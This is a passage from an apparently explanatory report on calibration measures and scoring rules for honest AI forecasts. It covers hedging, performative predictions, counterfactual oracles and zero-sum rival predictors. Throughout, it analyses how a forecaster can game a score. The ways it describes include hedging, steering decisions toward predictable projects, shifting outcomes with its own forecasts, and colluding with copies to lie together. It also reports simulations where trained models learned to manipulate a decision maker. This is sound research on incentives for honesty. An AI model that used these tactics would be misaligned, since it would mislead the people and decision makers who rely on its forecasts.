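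The proof fails if the forecaster sees outcomes along the way, because they can then choose later forecasts to offset earlier luck. Suppose a forecaster predicts heads on ten flips of a fair coin, which all land tails, and then predicts ten events that are certain to happen. An honest forecaster switches from 50% to 100% and gets a two-bin error of 0.0625, while one who keeps saying 50% gets an error of zero.

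It also fails for correlated events. Suppose two questions always have the same answer, which has a 50% chance of being "yes". Reporting 50% for both gives an expected error of 0.25. Reporting 21% for one and 79% for the other reduces it to about 0.20, because the boundary often puts the two questions in different bins. Each bin's error is squared, so splitting the error between two bins makes the total smaller.

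Even when the proof applies, the incentive to share information is weak. For a calibrated forecaster, the expected error is the expected Brier loss divided by T. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from a pool in which half have a 40% chance of being "yes" and half have a 60% chance. Honest forecasts are exactly optimal, with an expected error of 0.00024, but saying 50% every time raises it only to 0.00025.

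Developers who prefer ordinary bins can get the same guarantee by sorting the forecasts, dividing them into groups of equal size, and adding up the squared totals. With 1,000 forecasts, Hartline and colleagues would use ten groups of 100. Equal sizes matter because the usual squared version of ECE divides by the size of each bin, so a forecaster can reduce the effect of luck by moving forecasts between bins.

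### Confidence in a chosen answer

Language models often choose an answer and state how confident they are in it. Lu and colleagues show that a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no events is not necessarily truthful in this setting, because the model's choice of answer also determines which event the evaluator will check.

Suppose that on each of n questions, one answer has a 50% chance of being right, another has 40% and a third has 10%. A model that honestly chooses the first answer with 50% confidence has an expected error of 0.25/n, all of it due to chance. A model that chooses the third answer with 10% confidence is also calibrated, but its expected error is only 0.09/n, because results vary less by chance when an answer is nearly always wrong. A model can therefore expect a better score on this measure by choosing the worst answer.

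Lu and colleagues fix this by adding the share of wrong answers divided by n. If the chosen answer has a chance q of being right and the model states its confidence correctly, the expected error becomes (1 − q²)/n. That is 0.75/n for the best answer and 0.99/n for the worst, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right and report its real probability. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* balances correctness and confidence in the same way. The added term is never more than 1/n, so it has little effect on the calibration measure in a large test.

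Lu and colleagues also compared these measures on image classifiers trained to recognise 100 kinds of object. They saved many versions of one classifier during training and ranked them by calibration error. When the standard measure used 2,000 bins, more accurate versions tended to rank as better calibrated, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between calibration error and classification error. With five bins, the correlation was −0.28, so more accurate versions tended to rank as worse calibrated. For the corrected confidence measure, the correlation fell from almost 1 to 0.27. It fell only from 0.99 to 0.88 for a truthful measure that checks each of the 100 classes separately.

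Some of this stability comes from the luck term, which is smaller for calibrated models with more informative predictions. These measures therefore partly reflect how informative a model's predictions are, especially in a small test. That may be a drawback for a developer who wants to measure only the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

### Question sets and forecasting agents

Grading a language model's confidence on separate questions fits the batch setting well. If the model answers each question in a new conversation and never sees the results, it can't use later answers to repair earlier bad luck. The questions are independent if the developer draws them at random from a large pool, but not if the test contains many versions of the same question. To publish a calibration figure, a developer could use the two-bin measure for yes-or-no questions and the corrected confidence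 measure when the model chooses its own answer.

The guarantee of truthfulness holds whether or not the model is calibrated, but Lu and colleagues need calibrated models for their results about ranking. They warn that language models may remain poorly calibrated after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, in which case a truthful measure might not rank them by how useful their forecasts are.

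For training, a proper score is usually better. It scores each answer separately and makes honesty optimal even if the questions are related. It isn't complete, but this matters little for a reward, which only needs to be higher for better reports.

An agent that predicts each day whether a software build will fail, and then sees the result, is in the sequential setting. If the developer rewards it for a low ECE over its whole record, and it can remember that record, it has a reason to repair the record with dishonest forecasts. Hiding the results until the end would prevent this, but the agent would lose information it needs for later forecasts. Successive builds are also likely to fail for related reasons, so even then the two-bin measure wouldn't be exactly truthful.

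The developer could instead reward each forecast with the Brier score and use a thresholded measure to report calibration. This works best for long records. With 100 forecasts, the kernel bounds guarantee that honesty is within 10% of optimal only if the threshold and the weight on the Brier term are both about 0.16. With that threshold, an agent whose forecasts are all 15 percentage points too high might face little or no calibration penalty.

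## Can forecasts be honest and also safe for everyone who acts on them?

Several of the nearly truthful calibration measures treat forecasts with similar probabilities alike. A forecaster can therefore score well on them while misleading people who act on the forecasts, such as someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is above 50%.

### Regret

A builder can cover wet cement for £10, and rain on uncovered cement does £100 of damage, so covering it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Suppose it rains on half the days. A forecaster who always says 0% or 100%, and is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry ones, has an average Brier loss of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every day. But a builder who trusts these forecasts leaves the cement uncovered on half the days, and it rains on a fifth of those. The builder's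 average daily cost is £15, made up of £5 for covers and £10 for damage, while covering the cement every day would cost £10.

The extra £5 is the builder's regret, which is how much worse someone does by acting on the forecasts than by sticking to the best single choice. The example adapts one from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), which proved that beating a constant forecast on any one bounded proper score doesn't protect every user from regret. A calibration measure protects users if a low value guarantees low regret for all of them, whatever their stakes.

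We can treat each user as a scoring rule. A user's loss depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and acting on the real probability never has a higher expected loss than acting on a wrong one. The loss is therefore a proper score. U-calibration error is the regret of the worst-off user:

UCal = max over S of [Σ S(pₜ, xₜ) − min over β of Σ S(β, xₜ)].

Here pₜ is the forecast for event t, and xₜ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. S can be any proper score with losses between −1 and 1, and β is a single forecast repeated for every event. The error is a total over all T events, not an average.

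Ordinary calibration is enough to keep the U-calibration error low, because nobody's average regret can exceed four times the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator can estimate the U-calibration error by checking only users like the builder, who act when the forecast is above some threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that any bounded proper score is essentially a mixture of these users' losses, and that the regret at the worst threshold gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two.

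However, U-calibration error can jump when forecasts barely change. Suppose the forecast is 49.99% on 50 wet days and 50.01% on 50 dry ones, and the umbrella carrier gains 1 for each right choice and loses 1 for each wrong one. They choose wrongly every day and lose 100 in total, while someone who did the same thing every day would break even, so the error is about 100. If every forecast moves by 0.01 percentage points to exactly 50%, the error falls to zero.

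### The impossibility theorem

Qiao and Zhao proved that this problem affects every measure that protects users, and that it can strongly reward dishonesty. Their theorem has three premises:

- The measure is complete, so the average error vanishes for someone who says 50% for fair coin tosses, and for anyone whose record is perfectly calibrated.
- The measure protects users, so its value is always at least some fixed fraction of the U-calibration error.
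- The forecaster knows the probability of each event, which can depend on earlier outcomes in any way and with any precision.

The first two premises already force the measure to jump. In the umbrella example, it has to be low when every forecast is 50%, because that record is calibrated, and high when the forecasts are 49.99% and 50.01%. Adding the third premise creates a truthfulness gap of O(√T) against Ω(T). This means that for some sequence of events, the honest forecaster's expected error grows in proportion to T, while a dishonest forecaster's grows no faster than √T. (The √T is the usual error from luck on fair coin tosses. For a measure with a different rate, the dishonest forecaster's error grows at that rate.)

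The proof uses a kind of binary search. The first event has a 50% chance. After each event that happens, the next probability goes up, and after each one that doesn't, it goes down. The move after event t is ε/2ᵗ, where ε is a small number. With ε equal to 0.16 percentage points, four days might look like this:

| Day | Chance of rain | Weather | Next move (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00% | Wet | +0.08 |
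| 2 | 50.08% | Dry | −0.04 |
| 3 | 50.04% | Dry | −0.02 |
| 4 | 50.02% | Wet | +0.01 |

The search ends at 50.03%, which is above the honest forecasts for both wet days and below those for both dry days. This always happens, because each move is larger than all the later moves combined. Someone with a threshold of 50.03% who trusts the honest forecasts is therefore wrong every day, and their regret grows in proportion to T.

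A dishonest forecaster says 50% every time. If ε is small enough, the events are almost indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, so completeness keeps this forecaster's error low. With 10,000 events, the U-calibration error is about 10,000 for the honest forecaster and 160 for the dishonest one. Scoring random subsets of the forecasts discourages people from lying later to make up for bad luck, but it doesn't help in this case because the same user is wrong on every subset.

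This gap is far larger than the one Gokul and colleagues guarantee for all complete and sound measures, but the lie is tiny, since each report is within ε of the truth. The harm is also less serious than it looks, because honest forecasts minimise expected loss for any user whose threshold was fixed in advance. This follows from the loss being a proper score. The user at 50.03% stands out only because we chose the threshold after seeing the weather. The theorem shows only that a forecaster may have to lie to minimise the expected regret of whoever turns out to be worst off.

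The construction also requires implausible precision. If ε is one percentage point, then after fewer than 50 events the moves become too small for an ordinary 64-bit number to represent.

### Hedging

U-calibration also rewards a more ordinary kind of dishonesty, in which forecasters pretend to be less certain than they are. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on 500 days and 80% on another 500, and the days are independent. An honest forecaster will usually have some bad luck. If it rains on 110 of the 20% days instead of 100, someone who acts when the chance of rain is above 21% would have done better by acting every day than by following the forecasts. The honest forecaster's expected U-calibration error is between about 12 and 25.

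A forecaster who hedges by saying 40% and 60% instead has almost no error. People with thresholds below 40% act every day, those with thresholds above 60% never act, and those in between act on exactly the days when rain is likely. None of them could have done better by making the same choice every day.

But some users could have done better with honest forecasts. Suppose a user can pay £30 to avoid £100 of damage. With honest forecasts, they pay only on the 80% days, and their average cost is £25 a day. With hedged forecasts, they pay £30 every day. U-calibration doesn't count this loss because it compares users only with the best fixed choice, which here is also to pay every day. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to events that always happen, and 0% to an equal number that never do, also has a U-calibration error of zero.

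Hedging doesn't require precision. Qiao and Zhao showed that it still lowers a forecaster's error when random noise shifts each probability around 20% or 80%. There, the honest forecaster's error grows at least as fast as the cube root of T, while the hedger's becomes exponentially small. Removing the incentive to hedge requires a different comparison.

### Step calibration

Qiao and Zhao's step calibration error compares outcomes with the forecasts themselves:

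stepCE = max over α of |Σ (xₜ − pₜ) for all forecasts pₜ ≤ α|.

For each cut-off α, the evaluator takes all the forecasts at or below it and finds the gap between the number of events that happened and the number the forecasts implied. The error is the largest of these gaps. In the last example, the hedger's forecasts of 40% imply 200 wet days, but only about 100 are wet, so the error is about 100. The honest forecaster's error comes entirely from luck and is typically around 10.

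Step calibration is complete and sound, and a low step calibration error protects users because the U-calibration error is at most eight times as large. A forecaster could still lie to offset errors caused by chance, so Qiao and Zhao average the step calibration error over random subsets of the forecasts. This makes honesty optimal up to a constant factor when the events are independent and their probabilities are fixed in advance.

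The impossibility theorem still applies to other events, so those also need smoothing. Only the events' probabilities are smoothed, not the forecasts, the outcomes or the users' thresholds. An adversary who knows all the earlier outcomes can choose any distribution for the next event's probability whose density is at most 1/c everywhere. For example, the probability could be equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of width c. The forecaster learns the exact probability before making a forecast.

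This stops the binary search, because an adversary with c = 0.01 can halve the range of probabilities only about seven times before the remaining interval is narrower than the noise. It also means that few honest forecasts fall very close to any given threshold, so a slight change in the threshold makes little difference. The proof can then check a limited number of thresholds, and at each one luck mostly cancels out. Under these conditions,

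honest error ≤ O(√log(1/c)) × lowest possible error + polylog(T/c),

where polylog(T/c) is a fixed power of the logarithm of T/c. The factor grows very slowly as the noise shrinks. Going from c = 0.1 to c = 0.000001 multiplies √log(1/c) by only about 2.4.

Qiao and Zhao also show that the factor can't be improved for this measure. An adversary can group events with similar probabilities and move the next group's probabilities up or down depending on whether the last group had more or fewer events than expected. Some cut-off then picks out the groups with more events than expected, so their excesses add up instead of cancelling out. The adversary can separate about log₂(1/c) groups this way.

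The guarantee is also weak for records of ordinary length. With c = 0.1 and 10,000 forecasts, the explicit upper bound on the honest error is more than 50,000. The error can't exceed 5,000 anyway, because the random subsets contain half the forecasts on average. If the events are close to coin tosses, the bound isn't useful until there are millions of forecasts. The measure may work much better in practice, since the constants in the proof weren't chosen to be as small as possible.

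### Rounding and noise

Later work changes how people use the forecasts instead of restricting the events. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, use a stricter kind of regret, which compares users' results with what they could have achieved by consistently replacing each action with another. They show that no measure can both bound this regret for people who act on the exact forecasts and be reliably low on samples from a calibrated forecaster. If every forecast in a sample is slightly different, someone looking back can match each one to its outcome, so even perfect forecasts seem to cause regret.

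The problem disappears if users round the forecasts before acting on them. An evaluator with T forecasts can use about T^(1/3) bins, and a calibrated forecaster's measured error then shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). Bairaktari and colleagues introduce a measure with soft bins that achieves a better, nearly optimal rate. Their measure is also continuous, which Qiao and Zhao show is impossible for a complete measure that protects people who act on exact forecasts.

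Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, instead keep exact forecasts and check calibration over intervals, much as step calibration does. Their measure protects users against errors that a consistent upward or downward adjustment could correct, but not against every error that reinterpreting the forecasts could correct. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) lets the designer choose which reinterpretations to consider, and gives conditions for efficiently finding a single correction that works as well for every user as any of them.

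Another option is to add noise to the forecasts. With noise of up to one percentage point in either direction, forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% each end up above the 50% threshold about half the time. The umbrella carrier is then right on 49.5% of days instead of none. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) proves that if the original forecasts are within an average distance δ of calibrated ones, suitable noise reduces the ECE to order √δ, and that no other way of processing the forecasts can guarantee a better rate. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to comparisons with nearby forecasters, even uncalibrated ones, once noise is added to those forecasters' predictions too.

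These results suggest a way to combine honesty and safety without assuming anything about how precise the events' probabilities are. A developer could score the original forecasts with the approximately truthful measure from Haghtalab and colleagues, which is based on smooth calibration, and add noise only when passing the forecasts to users. The drawback is that the guarantee for users scales with the square root of the smooth calibration error, so if luck alone produces an error of about 0.01, the guarantee is of order 0.1.

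### Confidence in AI products

A developer who tests a language model on separate questions doesn't need to worry about the binary search. As Hartline and colleagues note, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply when the forecaster makes all the forecasts in advance. Even for a coding agent whose results affect its later tasks, nothing is likely to set the chance of success precisely to dozens of decimal places. Hedging is the more realistic danger, because it helps the forecaster even on independent questions. Rewarding a model for low U-calibration error could train it to understate its confidence.

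The confidence ratings that models give cluster on a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in answers about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. If the underlying beliefs cluster in the same way, they violate Qiao and Zhao's assumption that no single probability comes up repeatedly.

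But this violation is mostly harmless. The binary search needs endlessly many slightly different probabilities. If the honest forecasts can take only 28 fixed values, the evaluator has only about 28 sums to check, and luck mostly cancels out in each one. Stated ratings may be rounded versions of smoother beliefs, and rounding to the nearest five points would change each report by up to 2.5 points. Over 10,000 answers, that could add as much as 250 to the step calibration error if the changes all went the same way. A coarser scale may not lose useful information, though, since all the models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100.

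Clusters of identical ratings matter more when a product has one fixed cut-off. GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers a rating of exactly 95, so a product that acts on ratings of "at least 95" would behave very differently from one that acts on ratings "above 95". Only 85% of the answers rated exactly 95 were right, so someone who needed 90% accuracy would be worse off trusting them.

A fixed cut-off makes it easier to reward honesty, because the developer doesn't have to protect people with every possible threshold. Suppose a program merges a model's code change only if the model reports more than 90% confidence that it works. The developer could give the model a reward of 0.1 for a merged change that works, −0.9 for one that fails and 0 if the change isn't merged. If the change has a chance p of working, merging it has an expected reward of p − 0.9, which is positive only when p is above 0.9,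 so an honest report is optimal. The model would get the same reward for reporting 91% or 99%, but adding a small Brier penalty would make only the honest report optimal.

For a varied population, the developer could use users' average loss instead of the worst user's regret. Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone with threshold α pays α to act and loses 1 if they don't act and the event happens. For a forecast p and an outcome x, their average loss is

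(x − p)²/2 + x/2.

The first term is half the Brier loss, and the forecast can't affect the second, so honesty is exactly optimal. If missed warnings are especially harmful, the developer can give low thresholds more weight, and the score remains strictly proper as long as no range of thresholds has zero weight. A good average can still hide harm to people like the builder, whose forecaster did well on the Brier score. The developer should also measure regret at the thresholds where mistakes do the most harm, but keep it out of the reward so that training doesn't reward hedging.

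## Can a predictor stay honest when its prediction changes what happens?

Proper scoring rules make honesty optimal only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, as with a weather forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. This assumption can fail if someone uses the forecasts to choose an action, or if announcing the forecast changes the odds, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one.

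### Forecasts that choose an action

A company can try project A, which has a 50% chance of success, or project B, which has a 10% chance. It asks a predictor for both chances, picks the project with the higher forecast and scores the predictor by its Brier loss on that project. If the predictor is honest, the company picks A and the predictor's expected loss is 0.25. If the predictor says 5% for A and 10% for B, the company picks B and the expected loss is only 0.09, because B's result is easier to predict. The lie about A isn't penalized, because the company never tries A and so can't check that forecast.

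Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric score can fix this if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so the designer can write it without knowing which outcomes the decision maker wants. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains that such scores are attractive for AI because it is hard to specify everything people value.

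The same problem affects decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts take turns revising a forecast for each action, and the market pays them for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the action that the decision maker takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because only the solar forecast has improved. If the expert also falsely claims that wind is sure to fail, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under a Brier score that sums the squared errors for profit and loss.

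Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty strictly optimal only if every action always has some chance of being taken. Suppose that after some final forecast, the company would never try wind. Two experts who disagree only about wind would then expect the same score from any given report, so the same report would be best for both, even though it can't be honest for both. With a single predictor there are exceptions, but an arbitrarily small change to the forecast is enough to make them no longer apply.

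If every action is possible, the company can restore honesty by dividing the loss by the probability of the action it took. Suppose it takes the better-looking project 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The expected loss of an honest predictor is

0.95 × (0.25/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.34.

The probabilities cancel out, so the predictor gains nothing by changing which project looks better. Saying 5% for A now raises the expected loss to 0.54.

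Randomising reduces the company's chance of success from 50% to 48%. It could try B less often, but it would then have to multiply B's loss by a larger number. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the decision maker's maximum possible payment grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. They also doubt that people would keep a promise to randomise, since a manager who has just learned that one developer is slower won't want to hire that developer at random. For an AI system, Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. If the model's developer tries an action once in 1,000 cases, the model can learn about that action from only one of them.

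Some methods avoid deliberate randomness. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), several people report without seeing one another's reports. Each is unsure which action the combined reports will favour, and this uncertainty can replace a random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead scores forecasts of proxies that the decision maker can observe whatever it decides, so the forecasts are only as useful as the proxies.

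### Giving the predictor a stake

The company could also ask the predictor to recommend a project and reward it if the project succeeds. Suppose the predictor gives its recommended project a chance r of success. The company follows the recommendation and pays ry − r²/2, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is half the simplest reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, so the predictor again does best by reporting the real chance p, and it should recommend the project with the highest p. An honest predictor's expected reward is p²/2, which is 0.125 for project A and 0.005 for B.

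Rewarding success matters even more when an agent forecasts its own work, because under the Brier score alone, a coding agent could predict a 0% chance of success, write a program that fails, and get a perfect score.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret payments like this as selling the predictor shares in the project. Each share pays out according to how well the project turns out, and the price rises as the predictor buys more. The predictor stops buying when the price reaches the expected value of a share, which reveals that value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper score of this kind works by giving or selling shares.

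They also prove that such a score can't strictly reward honesty about anything else in the project's outcome, such as its variance or the probability of a disaster. A bonus for predicting the variance correctly would give the predictor a reason to recommend projects whose results are easy to predict. With several experts, the score must not let any of them profit from the project's failure, and experts with no useful information still expect to be paid.

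The company must also be able to measure how much it values each outcome. Hudson points out that this measurement can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's preferences or their ability to report them. An AI system that gains from favourable reports might then recommend actions that produce favourable reports instead of good results.

### Forecasts that change the odds

Sometimes a forecast affects an event without anyone choosing between actions. Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a fundraising appeal will reach its target, and people give more if success looks likely. If the newspaper announces a chance r, the real chance becomes 0.3 + 0.25r. A forecast of 40% is self-consistent, because announcing it makes the chance exactly 40%. But it doesn't have the lowest expected Brier loss:

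| Forecast | Resulting chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 35% | 38.75% | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.23875 |
| 30% | 37.5% | 0.00563 | 0.23438 | 0.24 |

The best forecast is 35%. Announcing slightly less than 40% makes the appeal more likely to fail, which makes the result easier to predict. For small changes, this benefit grows in proportion to the size of the lie, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of that size.

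Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that no strictly proper score avoids the problem. For any such score and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, forecasts can influence the event in a way that makes a different forecast score better than the self-consistent one, even if it is the only self-consistent forecast.

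The proof starts with an event whose chance always equals the forecast. Every forecast is then self-consistent, but some have a better expected score than others under a strictly proper scoring rule. If the influence is slightly weaker, only one forecast is self-consistent, but another can still score better by making the outcome more predictable. Suppose a forecast of r gives the event a chance of 0.05 + 0.9r. The only self-consistent forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Announcing 100% makes the event 95% likely and reduces the expected loss to 0.05.

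Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both self-consistent and optimal. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of scores that don't in a model that includes audits.

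The lie is small if the forecast has little influence. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast changes the chance by at most L points. For the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the gap between the best forecast r and the resulting chance f(r) becomes

|r − f(r)| ≤ L × |r − 1/2|.

If L is less than 1, the distance between r and the self-consistent forecast is at most L/(1 − L) × |r − 1/2|. The fundraising example reaches both limits, with gaps of 3.75 and 5 percentage points. If L were 0.02, the forecast would be at most one percentage point from the resulting chance.

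For yes-or-no events, other proper scores can make the gap as small as the designer likes, but they penalise some mistakes far more than others. Suppose L is 0.25 and the designer wants the gap to be at most one point. The exponential score that Oesterheld and colleagues use would then penalise a small error near 90% about 500 million times as heavily as an equal error near 10%. A model trained on it might learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every score with this kind of guarantee, the penalty for a small error varies exponentially across probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small, and the error the designer has to accept is at least proportional to L when L is small.

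They also simulated the Brier score with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Forecasts often had a strong influence in these simulations, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be in practice.

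The model's forecasts also depend on how the developer trains it. Suppose the developer trains it to match the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts, publishes new forecasts and repeats the process. Starting from 30%, the fundraising forecasts become 37.5%, then 39.4%, then 39.8%, and approach 40%. The outcomes in each round are already settled, so the model can't improve its score by changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Reinforcement learning on live forecasts would instead push the model towards 35%, because publishing each forecast affects the outcome used to score it.

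Training on past outcomes isn't a complete safeguard. Hudson notes that a model might learn to search for forecasts that will score well, and continue to do so when its forecasts influence the outcome. Developers could also select for manipulation by keeping the models with the best records on live forecasts.

### Several honest forecasts, or none

An honest report matches what the reporter believes, but when a prediction changes what happens, the belief depends on the report. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches what the predictor believes after making it.

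Several forecasts can meet this standard, so honesty alone may not determine which one to publish. In their example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, because depositors withdraw their money if they expect others to do so. The choice of forecast therefore largely determines whether the bank fails. The Brier loss is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so a predictor restricted to honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer 10%, which would probably save the bank. Without that restriction, the predictor would get its best Brier score by forecasting a 100% chance of a run, which would make a run 94.6% likely.

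There may also be no self-consistent forecast. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. For them, a forecast of 70% or less leads to a 90% risk and a higher forecast leads to a 20% risk, so no forecast can be right. If the hospital repeatedly retrained a model on the results, its forecasts would swing back and forth across the threshold. The forecast with the lowest Brier loss is 70%, which denies these patients the extra care.

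A self-consistent forecast always exists if the chance of the event changes continuously with the forecast. The hospital could achieve this by raising the probability of extra care steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 65% to 75%. The honest forecast would then be about 68%. But only 31% of these patients would get extra care, although all of them need it.

The difficulty comes from asking for a single number. A doctor needs to know that the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Both forecasts can be honest, because each specifies what the hospital does. But the hospital would then use the forecasts to decide whether to give extra care, which again gives the predictor an incentive to mislead. A predictor could claim that extra care raises the risk above 90%. The hospital would withhold the care, and the predictor's expected Brier loss would be 0.09 instead of 0.16.

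### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. With their counterfactual oracle, a random draw decides whether people read each answer. Usually they do, and the oracle gets a reward of zero. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and gives the oracle a proper score. A hidden answer can't influence the event, so the oracle does best by honestly forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

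Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company's profit became 70% of that original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 once people saw a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have matched the company's profit after publication. An oracle trained this way can be honest about what would happen if nobody read its forecast and still be wrong about what will happen when people do.

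Readers of the forecast therefore need to know what people would do without it. If patients without a forecast get no extra care, the oracle reports a 90% risk, and the doctors correctly provide the care. If those patients all get extra care, the oracle reports 20%, and doctors who follow the 70% rule withhold the care that would have kept the risk low.

Hiding forecasts can also do harm, much like taking actions at random. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 of these patients, gives no extra care by default and hides 1% of the forecasts. Ten patients then miss out on extra care, and on average seven more people die. The harm is much smaller for questions such as next month's profits, where readers can easily do without an occasional answer.

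The method assumes that the automatic system can settle the question without being manipulated, and that the hidden answer has no influence. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first oracle is forecasting what happens when they read the second one's answer. If the two oracles are copies, that answer may be the same as the hidden one, so the first oracle's forecast can still affect the outcome it is scored on. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again after an answer has been hidden. Separate companies would also have to hide their answers to the same question at the same time. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* lists interactions between oracles among the factors that determine this approach's safety.

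### Rival predictors

Hudson avoids both randomness and hidden answers by making two or more predictors compete. Each predictor forecasts the result of every action, and its score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so the scores always add up to zero. The decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then picks the action that looks best based on those forecasts.

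In the company's case, B's predictability no longer gives either predictor an advantage, because it reduces both predictors' losses equally. Suppose both predictors say 5% for A, so the company picks B. Either one could honestly say 50% instead. The company would then pick A, and the honest predictor's expected Brier loss would be 0.45² ≈ 0.20 lower than its rival's. If both say 60% for B, either one could honestly say 10%. The company would still pick B because of the rival's forecast, and the honest predictor's expected loss would be 0.5² = 0.25 lower.

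Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. No other kind of symmetric score can achieve this. The incentive to be honest about the other actions is weaker, because a predictor loses nothing by misjudging an action nobody takes. A decision maker who wants reliable forecasts for several actions can randomise among them and leave out any that would be disastrous.

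Competition can also help when a forecast changes the odds. In the fundraising example, suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasts and scores each predictor by its rival's Brier loss minus its own. The loss from luck cancels out, and each predictor's best forecast is 40% whatever the other predicts. But in the bank example, the predictors could agree on either 10% or 90% and score zero either way.

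The proofs assume that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. To see why this matters, suppose that in the market for solar and wind, one predictor wrongly believes solar has a 2/3 chance of making a profit, while its rival knows the chance is 1/3. A company that trusts the more favourable forecast will pick solar, although wind has a better chance. The informed predictor also wants the company to pick solar, because its rival is wrong about solar.

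Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a decision maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecasts looked better. Hudson deliberately let training take into account how the forecasts affected the decision. With ordinary scoring, the models became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving.

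A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Zero-sum training reduced this behaviour. It worked faster, and produced more accurate final forecasts, when the two competing forecasts differed slightly than when training ignored the forecasts' influence. The method can therefore work when the incentive to manipulate is strong, but the environment was far simpler than the settings where people would use a language model's advice.

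### Copies and collusion

The rivals in these experiments were copies of one model. In one version they made identical forecasts, and in the other Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to make the forecasts differ. Identical copies always tie, but they can still learn. To train one copy, the method holds its rival's forecasts fixed and calculates how a small change to the copy's own forecasts would affect its score. The copy can raise its score by becoming more accurate about the chosen action, but not by steering the decision maker to a different action, because the copies tie on every action.

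A more capable model might realise that its copy will always give the same answer it does. It would then expect a score of zero for any answer, honest or not. The same is true of two different models that agree to lie together. Under zero-sum scoring, they can't gain or lose points as a pair. If both preferred project B for some other reason, they could both say 5% for A without losing any points.

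A third predictor that knew the truth and wasn't part of the agreement could break it. If it reported 50% for A, the company would pick A. The third predictor would expect to score about 0.20, while the other two would each expect to lose about 0.10. Models from the same developer may not provide this protection, because they could share both the false belief and the reason to collude.

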